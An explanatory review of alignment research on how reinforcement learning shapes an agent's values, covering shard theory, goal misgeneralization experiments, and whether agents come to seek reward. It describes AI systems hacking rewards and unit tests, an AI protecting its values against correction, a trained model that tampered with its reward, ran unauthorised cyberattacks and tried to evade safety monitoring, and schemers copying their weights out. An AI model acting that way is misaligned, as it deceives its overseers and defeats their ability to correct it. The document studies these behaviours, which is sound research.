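Researchers have looked for, but not found, a goal that a powerful agent could safely maximise in order to make diamonds, or one that would make it copy a single strawberry and then do nothing else. Turner argues that if the strawberry task is about as intractable as the whole of human values, the complexity of the goal can't be the main obstacle, whereas the usual conclusion is that alignment must be very hard if even these goals are out of reach. He attributes the difficulty to robust grading, the requirement that a goal stay safe when a powerful agent maximises it.

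Turner's reasoning is sound. Robust grading might fail whether shaping an AI's values is easy or hard, and if so, its failure doesn't show which is true. But this reasoning gives his own approach little support. Researchers found the failures by imagining an agent maximising some rule and looking for ways it could go wrong. When Turner wrote, nobody had shaped a powerful AI into wanting diamonds either, so neither approach had succeeded. The strawberry task also requires the AI to stop afterwards, and if the real difficulty is giving a powerful system any precise aim, shaping will face it too. Turner calls the record "weak evidence" against the inner/outer approach, which seems about right.

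### How to train an AI to want diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* sets out what Turner would do instead. Choosing diamonds lets him set aside the complexity of human values. The plan counts as a success if the AI wants diamonds and makes a lot of them, even if it also wants other things and kills everyone. Turner says he made up many of the details and expects some to be wrong.

Training begins without rewards. A large network learns to predict images, text and other data, then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. After these two stages, the network should have a concept of diamonds much like a person's. This assumes that the concept is natural enough for a network to learn on its own.

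The trainers then put the robot near a diamond and reward it for going closer. In other trials they swap the diamond for a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the robot for approaching. Turner expects the updates to strengthen something like "if there is a diamond, go to it", because the network already has a concept of diamonds, and few other concepts separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. He assumes the robot doesn't yet know it is in training, so it can't behave well just to protect some other aim. He also assumes a few mistakes by the trainers would only slightly weaken its desire for diamonds.

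Next, the robot chooses between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. It gets a penalty for taking the certain diamonds and a reward for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This should teach the robot to prefer more diamonds in expectation, at least in similar situations.

The tasks then become harder, with difficult mazes and stronger chess opponents, and each ends with a diamond and a reward. The robot has to become much more intelligent to succeed. It also develops desires for games and power, and weaker ones for human approval and for reward itself. Turner expects diamonds to remain its main interest because they are present at every reward, while the other things it wants are present only some of the time. This assumes that training builds on the diamond-seeking computations that already work and doesn't replace them with something stranger that works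 better.

Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds, it will avoid updates that would weaken that desire, perhaps by switching off its own learning or restoring an earlier copy of itself. So diamonds have to be what it mainly wants before it can interfere with its training.

Finally, the AI resolves the conflicts among its desires. An urge to look at nearby diamonds might make it miss a brief chance to acquire 100 distant ones, even though it could have looked at the nearby ones afterward. Turner expects it to rewrite itself around one stable set of preferences in which diamonds count heavily, because its strong desire for diamonds would lead it to reject any set that produced fewer of them.

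This last stage looks the weakest to me. A desire that is strong in mazes may be weak when the AI is thinking about how to rewrite itself, whereas a desire for power is useful almost everywhere. Turner lists a related problem among his open questions. An AI that believed it was a robot and then discovers that it runs on a server farm may no longer have a clear idea of what being near a diamond means. He later agreed that this process "seems sensitive in some ways" and called for a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

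Even so, the plan avoids the need for robust grading, because the trainers only have to recognise a diamond and nobody has to judge a superintelligence's plans.

### Would the agent learn the trainers' mistakes?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought most pieces of Turner's plan were basically right, but that it had a fatal flaw because it requires the trainers to label every object correctly. If they make mistakes, he expects the AI to learn whatever earns reward from those trainers, mistakes included. The dangerous mistake is to reward something they don't want, such as a fake diamond that fools them. Occasionally failing to reward a real diamond matters much less.

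Suppose that 600 of 1,000 trials show a real diamond and 20 show a convincing glass fake. A tendency to go to diamonds earns 600 rewards, and a tendency to go to anything that looks like a diamond to a person earns 620. Wentworth expected a tendency's influence to grow exponentially with the number of rewards it earns. If each extra reward doubled that influence, the 20 fakes would make the second tendency about a million times as strong as the first. Turner expected the damage to be roughly proportional to the error rate, which would make the second tendency only about 3% stronger. Wentworth later said that exponential growth wasn't obvious and that his conclusion didn't depend on it, since long training on varied data might also favour the tendency that fits the mistakes in the rewards.

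Pope doubted that an AI would work out what was generating its rewards. People don't usually aim to activate their own reward circuits, and they had to learn from neuroscience that the circuits exist. Wentworth answered that the AI needs only a simple pattern in the errors, not a theory of the trainers. In one well-known experiment, people rewarded a simulated gripper for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover in front of the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it.

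Pope then suggested that the AI would learn many overlapping versions of the concept, and might end up preferring well-cut stones. Wentworth wasn't reassured, because if every version is slightly wrong, many of them will probably fail in the same situations.

Wentworth also noticed that the plan rewards the AI for being near diamonds but not for making them, so the AI might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He found this problem by asking what an agent that maximised its reward would do. Turner doesn't think the answer predicts how a trained AI will behave, but asking was useful here. Turner agreed that the trainers could reward diamond-making directly, though he thought a strong desire to acquire diamonds would probably lead the AI to make them anyway.

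Turner came to accept that the trainers might have to give reliably good feedback in the situations the AI actually meets, but he still denied that they need a grader that is right about every plan the AI could imagine. I think he is right that reliable feedback is a much weaker requirement. A jeweller with good equipment could probably meet it for diamonds, but it is harder to meet for human values. In the rubric experiments, even the stronger grader still gave some false credit.

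Researchers could test how much a few bad labels matter by planting a known number of fakes in the training data and seeing which objects the trained agent prefers.

Another commenter questioned whether early lessons survive in very large networks. As networks grow, each update changes them less, so training may start to resemble ideal statistical reasoning, in which the order of the evidence makes no difference. If so, a desire for diamonds would get no lasting advantage from having formed first. The commenter allowed that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect of order, but thought it too good to be true that training would depart from ideal reasoning in exactly the ways alignment needs. Turner cites a finding that networks with different designs learn examples in a similar order. That suggests researchers could study the early stages in small models,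 but it doesn't show that what a network learns first will last.

### Choices nobody knows how to make

In the original title of *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), Charlie Steiner said that shard theory alignment plans require magic. Steiner used "magic" as a reminder that we don't know how to do some of the steps, but changed the title after Turner complained that readers would think the plans were impossible.

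One such step is choosing the training tasks. If they are too simple, the AI can succeed with habits that have nothing to do with people. If they become hard too quickly, it may learn something that works better than doing nothing but isn't what anyone intended. Steiner compares this to teaching someone chess by making them play a very strong program repeatedly and rewarding each capture, which will teach them to trade pieces but not to win.

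The content of the tasks also matters, because different choices could produce different values. To teach an AI human values, developers have to decide whether it should help individuals or groups, which ones, and over what period. They also have to decide what to reward in moral dilemmas, or whether to leave dilemmas out of training. Turner's plan avoids this kind of problem because everyone agrees that five chairs are not a diamond. He expected such plans to be harder to write for human values.

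Timing is the other difficulty. An AI that starts protecting its values too early will preserve crude ones, and one that starts too late will already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Steiner saw no way to tell when the right moment had come or to make the AI start then.

Turner wasn't convinced that there is a narrow safe zone with failure on either side. He thought good values might form so readily that most sensible choices would work. The plan could then succeed without further research, although nobody could justifiably be sure of this beforehand. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that values form so readily. A plan has to work despite the mistakes its developers are likely to make, and those depend on how well they understand the problem.

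Steiner seems right about what developers need before they take the risk, even if Turner turns out to be right about how training works. Both recommended training agents in video games and simulations of moderate complexity and trying to predict how different sets of tasks would affect what the agents learned.

### What if the agent never stops learning?

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) considers a kind of AI, not yet built, that would work somewhat like a brain and keep learning as it acts. A part called the critic would learn to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and the AI would choose plans that the critic rates highly. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda would change the AI's beliefs but not its desires. Its desires would change when a reward updates the critic, and each update would bring them closer to matching the reward function,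 including its flaws.

In a simplified version, each experience moves the critic's value V for an action towards the reward r that followed:

new V = V + α(r − V)

Suppose good early training has taught the cleaning robot to avoid blocking its camera, so V starts at −1, but a flaw in the reward function pays +1 whenever the camera is blocked. With a learning rate α of 0.1, one accidental blocking raises V to −0.8. V is above zero after the seventh accident and reaches 0.76 after the twentieth, so the robot now favors blocking its camera despite its good early training.

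V stays at −1 only if the robot never blocks the camera or something prevents the update. Byrnes similarly avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start craving them. He cites Turner's diamond plan as a case where an AI protects good desires in this way. But an AI with bad desires could use the same methods to resist correction.

Turner cites a medical case, described in a 1986 journal article, of a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve pain and could adjust the current herself. For two years she stimulated herself, sometimes for whole days, neglected her husband and children, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. Turner uses the case to argue that human reward circuitry would be a terrible thing to maximise. But it also supports Byrnes, since she presumably cared about her family before the electrode was implanted and still neglected them once she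 could stimulate herself.

Developers could stop updating the AI's desires at some point, but Byrnes thinks a complete stop would be too crude. The AI would keep discovering things its old desires didn't cover, and how it extended those desires could depend on accidents of early training. He describes the choice between too much updating and too little as "pick your poison".

He therefore thinks the reward function still matters a great deal. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. Nobody knows what reward would make a powerful agent care about people. A penalty for lying, for example, applies only when the grader notices the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught.

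Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) suggests looking for rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. The idea is modelled on human compassion. Most people would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small treat, even if nobody could ever find out. Byrnes thinks this is because just imagining the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present, and keeps using what it learned, without updating it, when they are absent. So a person who gets away with harming somebody far away doesn't gradually learn that such harm is fine.

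Such a reward wouldn't describe kindness any more than a taste for sugar describes juice. Byrnes and Turner therefore agree that the reward doesn't have to express the goal. They disagree about whether its flaws stop mattering once an agent has good desires, largely because they have different agents in mind. Turner is thinking of an agent that takes control of its own learning before the flaws do much harm, while Byrnes is thinking of one that may keep learning from them. Byrnes expects most agents with long-term aims to try to protect their desires, but he notes that they might fail.

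Today's language models fall somewhere in between. Byrnes says that aligning the agents he has in mind would be much harder than aligning current language models, which learn much from human text before they receive any reward. A commenter on his proposal replied that reinforcement learning is a growing part of their training too, often with rewards from another model that interprets a written constitution. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, its goals can't drift towards the reward function while people use it, but they can still drift during a long training run, when the model has many chances to find the grader's mistakes.

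Copying human social drives might not be enough either. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways it could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Its desires about outcomes might eventually crowd out its desire to behave well. And human honesty and helpfulness may depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a superintelligence.

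## Can an agent's values be predicted from its training?

Turner's diamond plan and Byrnes's search for better rewards both depend on predicting what values an agent will learn. In 2022, Turner wrote that there was no science of how training generalises, and Udell expected attempts to predict learned values to fail. Researchers have since begun to study the question with small agents in games and mazes, where they can train hundreds on different schedules and observe which goals each one pursues.

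### Coins, keys and cheese

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

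Agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was randomly placed in just 2% of training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A shard theorist can easily explain this, since the agents had picked up a key before every reward in training, but that explanation came after the result was known.

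*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) examined the internals and behavior of a network that Langosco's team had trained to find cheese, which was always in the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers used three distances to predict its choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for path length.

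They also found 11 channels in one layer of the network that tracked the cheese. Raising a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, often drew the agent to a different part of the maze, though it didn't work everywhere.

This fits shard theory's picture of several goals that become active in different contexts. But the researchers predicted a finished network's behaviour from the maze it was in, not its goals from its training. Before publishing their first account, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they asked for predictions. One reader guessed that the agent would generally head for the top right but turn aside for nearby cheese. This was a good guess, but the reader had already talked to the team about the results.

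### Training agents on coloured shapes

To link training to values, researchers need many agents that were trained differently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put each agent in small mazes containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Each goal had one of four shapes (cross, plus sign, diamond or ring) and one of three colours (red, black or blue), so there were 12 possible goals.

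Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made copies of these 12 agents and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. This gave them 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total.

For the test, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one, if either, the agent reached first. They added green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 276 pairs, and ran each agent through 100 mazes per pair. The rewards had never given these agents any reason to prefer one object over another when both were present, so they might have behaved erratically.

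The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, where a bigger gap between two scores meant a more one-sided choice. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including another 190 that Brown and Young trained with schedules that included a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

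The scores depended on what the agent had trained on. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage of training contained neither.

Earlier training also affected what an agent learned next. When an agent already trained on another red object moved on to red crosses, its preference for red grew, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking: an animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light.

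### A formula for learned values

Brown and Young's agents have 4.8 million parameters each. Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, replaces those parameters with ten numbers that determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The model simulates training by raising the goal object's value until that value reaches a target.

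In the simplest version, every feature is equally easy to learn and there are no distractors. The formula is then

new w = w + [(T − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²] × φ

Here w is the list of feature values, T is the target, and φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the rest. The goal's current value is φ·w, and ‖φ‖² is the number of features the goal has, which is always two. The model divides the shortfall between the goal's current value and the target equally between the goal's colour and shape. This is a projection, the smallest change in w that reaches the target.

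Suppose the features are red, black and cross, all values start at 0, and the target is 4. A red cross is (1, 0, 1). Its value is 0, which is 4 short of the target, so red and cross gain 2 each. The agent then trains on a black cross, which is (0, 1, 1). Cross is already worth 2, so the shortfall is only 2, and black and cross gain 1 each.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
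| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second and third rows reproduce the main findings. Both agents finished on black crosses, but the one that started on red crosses still values red at 2. It values crosses at 3 instead of 2 because both its goals were crosses. It values black at only 1 instead of 2 because it already valued crosses, which left a smaller shortfall to make up.

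The second and fourth rows show that order matters, because reversing the two goals leaves the agent valuing black more than red. If the goals had been a red cross and a black ring, each of the four features would have ended at 2 in either order. In their experiments, Brown and Young likewise saw strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

The model also predicts the agent's choices by applying a softmax to the objects' values, with a value of 0 for reaching neither object. After training on red crosses and then black crosses, a red cross has a value of 5 and a black cross has a value of 4, so the agent should choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though it was most recently rewarded for reaching black ones.

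The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others and estimates these differences from the data. With the fitted numbers, training on a black cross puts about 87% of the added value on the shape and 13% on the colour. For a red cross, the split is about 67% to 33%. Training on crosses also makes rings and plus signs less attractive. The fitted target is about 1.4, and the example uses 4 only for convenience.

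Distractors change the result in the simple model. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the maze also contains a red ring. If all values start at 0, the first update raises the value of "cross" twice as much as the value of "red" and lowers the value of "ring". A trainer who wanted an agent to care about crosses of any colour could therefore add red objects of other shapes. Turner's diamond plan relies on a similar contrast between diamonds and other objects.

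### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones. The order-blind version uses the goals an agent trained on but not their order, and another uses only the last training stage. The errors below are KL divergences between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
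|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The accuracy figures exclude near-ties. The full model's accuracy falls to 79% when it is calculated only from agents' choices between the two objects, without counting how often they reached neither.

The middle column is the most impressive, because the model predicted the effects of a kind of training absent from the data used to fit it. Even in the first column, it does almost as well as any model of this type could, since fitting feature values directly to each agent's observed choices, instead of predicting them from its training, would reduce the error only to 0.125.

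However, the version that ignores order is nearly as good. The results are therefore strong evidence that an agent's whole training history shapes its values, and much weaker evidence that the order of training is important. This matters for Turner's plan, which relies on the desire for diamonds forming first. But the experiment may understate the effect of order. In the simple model, order matters only when two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. The gap between the two versions is also wider in the middle column.

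Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their model assumes that an agent's preference for red crosses is the sum of its preferences for red and for crosses. This suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit honesty or kindness. The preference for shape over colour may also not carry over to similar agents. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

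Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed why this matters in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), where they repeated the yellow-line experiment in simpler mazes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. When given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, though most were still good at solving mazes.

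This is likely because computers represent yellow as a mixture of red and green. Some agents had probably learned to spot the yellow line by its red component and others by its green, and both worked equally well in training. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent was an exception, strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line.

Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of goals partly substitute for extra seeds. That is reasonable for their averages, but it gives less assurance about any one agent. A company that trains one very expensive model needs to know what that particular model will value.

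### What changes inside the agent

Preference tests can't show how an agent produces its choices. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a write-up from June 2025, looked for goals inside an agent with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The researcher first tried to read the agent's current goal, such as which item it would craft next, from its internal activity. That activity revealed no more about the goal than the game screen did, and altering the activity didn't redirect the agent.

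Changing the weights worked better. The researcher gave copies of the agent extra training with a new reward, such as one for killing cows or making torches. Moving only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights into the original agent made it perform as well on the new task as the retrained copy. When the researcher moved the weights for two tasks at once, the agent usually pursued both.

The write-up compares these sets of weights to shards that respond to particular situations, and describes the resulting behavior as reflexive, with no sign of long-term planning. This is good evidence for the early stage of shard theory, in which a baby reaches for juice because a pouch is in view. The experiment doesn't test the later stages, in which shards influence plans and bargain with each other.

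An agent's internals can also keep changing after its behaviour has settled. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, trained agents to find cheese on a grid and varied how often the cheese was in the corner. The agents improved in distinct stages, and in the last stage their networks kept getting simpler even though their routes were already near-perfect. Two snapshots of an agent could therefore pass the same behavioural tests while working differently inside, and might respond differently to further training.

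### Why the starting point matters

Brown and Young's first-stage agents began with random weights, but language models begin reinforcement learning with many habits learned from human text and examples of good answers. In 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety research group, published simple mathematical models of how such a starting point could affect the result.

In these models, each update to an action's logit is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two actions both earn 1 and have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, while a third earns 0 and has a probability of 0.7. The average reward is 0.3, so both good actions have an advantage of 0.7. Their updates are proportional to 0.14 and 0.07, so the more common action gains more even though the rewards are equal. With a learning rate of 1, it goes from twice as likely as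 the other to about 2.15 times as likely after one update, and over a long run it comes to dominate.

Geodesic applies this to cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always works, so honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and hacks earn 1. If the model starts out equally likely to try either, it learns to hack. If hacking is rare at first, each update reinforces honest work more, and honest work becomes the norm. But once nearly every attempt is honest, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest work earns almost no more than the average while a hack earns 0.2 more. With enough further training, the model learns to hack anyway. In this example, starting with a model that rarely hacks only delays the problem, unless training stops in time or the developers fix the reward.

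Chance matters too, because real training samples a limited number of attempts at each step. With small samples, a model that started out mostly honest might happen to try a few hacks early on and then settle on hacking.

Another of Geodesic's models includes two motives. One leads to good work everywhere, and the other leads to equally good work in training but to failure elsewhere. Because the two earn the same reward, whichever starts out stronger becomes more dominant. The training curves look identical either way, so developers who watched only those curves couldn't tell which motive was becoming dominant. Geodesic says these models "definitely aren't proof" that language models behave this way.

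### Does any of this hold for language models?

The closest test so far is by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to imitate two characters in equal proportions. Every question was labeled A or B. "Alice" answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and "Bob" did the opposite. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

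The model became Alice almost all the time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions differed only in their label. Training on B instead produced Bob and the reverse pattern, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer B questions. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same effect.

In another version, the labels were years, and the model could imitate characters who refused any question dated after 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions stopped the refusals for 2025, and then training on 2026 questions stopped them for 2026, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent tasks would always find that it failed on the next year's tasks.

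These outcomes follow from the rule that training selects whichever existing policy earns the most reward on the training tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead, as in Geodesic's models. They describe their rule as a special case of the "behavioral selection model", which others have used to ask when agents will seek reward itself. But predicting the outcome from this rule requires knowing which policies the model contains. Developers of ordinary language models don't know this, while Barzdukas and colleagues did because they had put the policies there themselves.

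Studies of more ordinary training also find that early influences last. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the positions that language models take on value-laden questions. Finetuning on example answers largely set those positions, and later training on widely used preference data barely changed them. This resembles the persistence in Brown and Young's mazes, but the cause seems to be different. In the usual preference data, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values, so the model can learn little about values from the contrast. When the researchers built data with a wider gap between the values in the two answers, the later training did override the earlier values.

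A reward model's values also depend partly on the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama language models and those built on Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. A developer who knows only the preference data therefore can't fully predict what the reward model will favour, let alone what a policy trained on its scores will value.

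*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies an earlier stage, looking at what models read about AI before anyone trains them to be assistants. That text affected how well aligned the models were, and the effect was weaker after later training but didn't disappear. Geodesic now wants to find out how much a good starting point can protect a model during the heavy reinforcement learning that follows. It says the field has not yet seriously tested this.

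## Do trained agents come to pursue reward itself?

A trained agent might come to value coins, crosses or honest work, but it might instead come to value the reward that followed them. These agents can behave identically in training and differently later. A robot that cares about clean floors will keep cleaning after its owner switches off the grader, while a robot that cares about reward will no longer have a reason to clean.

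### Turner's claim

In 2022, Turner argued that reward is not the optimisation target of agents trained with reinforcement learning. He meant partly that a reward function doesn't measure how good different outcomes are. He also predicted that trained agents won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. The cleaning robot would meet the second condition if it reliably preferred a dirty floor with a +1 reward to a clean floor with no reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to have an internal concept of reward.

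His argument starts from how reward changes an agent during training. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, which were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later discovers the button, it may realise that pressing it would make it press the button more often in future, but nothing in its training has made it want that. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it could lead it to care about buttons and stop putting rubbish away.

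Some argue that because training selects agents for earning reward, it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it, such as the colour of the doors in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of each situation back to the situations that lead to it. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1,000 but takes 20 steps to reach from home. At a discount factor of 0.9, the drug is worth about 122 to someone at home, while staying there for a reward of 1 per step is worth only 10, so the algorithm chooses to go and get the drug. Turner argues that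 such guarantees cover every possible action, whereas a real agent learns only from what it has tried, just as people can learn from rewards all their lives without ever taking cocaine.

### Agents that plan for reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which use reward only to adjust the policy. A model-based algorithm instead learns to predict the results of each action, then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so an agent built this way pursues predicted reward by design.

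Turner accepted this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that has unlimited computing power and explicitly maximises reward, but he didn't think real training produces anything like it. He also doubted that adding a search procedure to a neural network, as chess programs do, would make it a reward optimiser. He guessed that this depends on how much of an agent's computation goes into searching while it acts.

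The writer Gwern Branwen objected that a model-free method can train a network that learns to plan internally. If so, limiting the claim to model-free training doesn't exclude agents that plan.

An agent that learns to plan won't necessarily plan for reward, since it could learn to plan routes to the end of a CoinRun level instead. But the objection is serious if the tasks keep changing and the agent can learn what to do only from its rewards. Suppose each episode presents a new row of slot machines, and the agent sees its winnings as it plays. No particular machine pays out in every episode, so a network that does well has to look for whichever machine is paying now. It would be hard to describe what such a network plans for without mentioning reward.

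### The argument Turner withdrew

Turner had also argued that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, before other goals took hold. But early on, an agent wouldn't know what reward is, so it would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Similarly, children care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

The argument doesn't fit language models, which learn about reward and graders from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2025 that he hadn't understood this three years earlier, and he withdrew the argument. If a model can already reason about what a grader will probably check, a reward can strengthen that reasoning as easily as any other.

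He now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, for this reason and two others. First, models' training data includes claims that clever AI systems always chase reward, and models may act out this stereotype. Second, developers have found models easier to steer than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimiser could probably get one by asking. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

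By then, many people thought Turner had been refuted, because language models so often cheat on coding tasks. He replied that a model that hardcodes the answers to unit tests is gaming its specification, which doesn't show that it pursues the reward number itself. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was plainly broken.

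That is weak support for a general claim about trained agents. A model might avoid editing its reward function because it expects to be caught, or because it has learned that such edits are wrong, and still choose most of its actions for the sake of its score. Turner acknowledged that nobody had data on this less dramatic kind of reward optimisation. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle the question. If it writes that it should do something to get more reward, it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase it learned from text about AI.

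A newer experiment also makes the low rate of tampering less reassuring. In Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments they knew to be hackable, taken from the company's real training. In simulated tests, this "Hacker-Opus" tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. The researchers concluded that it appears to seek reward in the current episode. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward in later episodes.

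The researchers deliberately chose environments that could reward cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the work as early research. But the result does mean that we can't assume trained models in general are reluctant to tamper just because one model was.

### Which motives does training favour?

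*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to compare reward-seeking with other motives. It treats a trained network as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect the network's behaviour in certain contexts. Much like shards, these patterns gain influence when they lead to actions that training strengthens.

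Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram to predict which patterns will gain influence. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The agent's actions determine both numbers, and the resulting reward determines which patterns still have influence when people use the agent.

Training can strengthen a motive that isn't aimed at the reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file where developers record its rewards. If its best way to raise that number is to write code that passes the tests, it will earn real reward and training will strengthen the motive. If it can edit the log file without affecting the reward used in training, it will do that, and training won't strengthen the motive.

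In the diagram, three kinds of motive can earn the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want to be selected by training, or something that leads directly to being selected. Reward-seekers are the best-known example, but an agent could also want influence over what the model does after release. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take these related motives seriously, because they carry different risks.

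Schemers have a goal, such as making a great many paperclips in the distant future, and being selected would help them achieve it. They earn reward in training so that they will have power later. If they found a better way to gain power, such as copying their weights to an outside computer, they might take it even if it meant getting less reward.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has a mixture of narrow drives that together happen to produce the best-scoring behaviour. A coding agent might have a drive to pass visible tests, another to get high scores from the reward model, and a habit of closing brackets. If developers use only a handful of graders, one drive for each may be enough to produce that behaviour.

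Developers could distinguish some of these motives by credibly offering the agent high reward for a harmful action, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test.

| Motive | Why it earns reward in training | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It wants reward | Accepts, even if developers will then try to remove the motive |
| Influence-seeking | Reward leads to influence after release | Refuses, to keep its cover |
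| Scheming | Influence after release serves a long-term goal | Probably refuses, to get released |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Each drive suits one kind of task | Depends on the drives |

The motives that developers intend are missing from the table because, with a flawed grader, they don't earn the maximum reward. If some tests contain errors, an agent that follows its instructions will fail them and earn less than an agent that only wants to pass tests. This makes the intended motives less likely but doesn't rule them out, since training rarely finds the best-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without using hacks that would have earned more reward, because the models never tried them.

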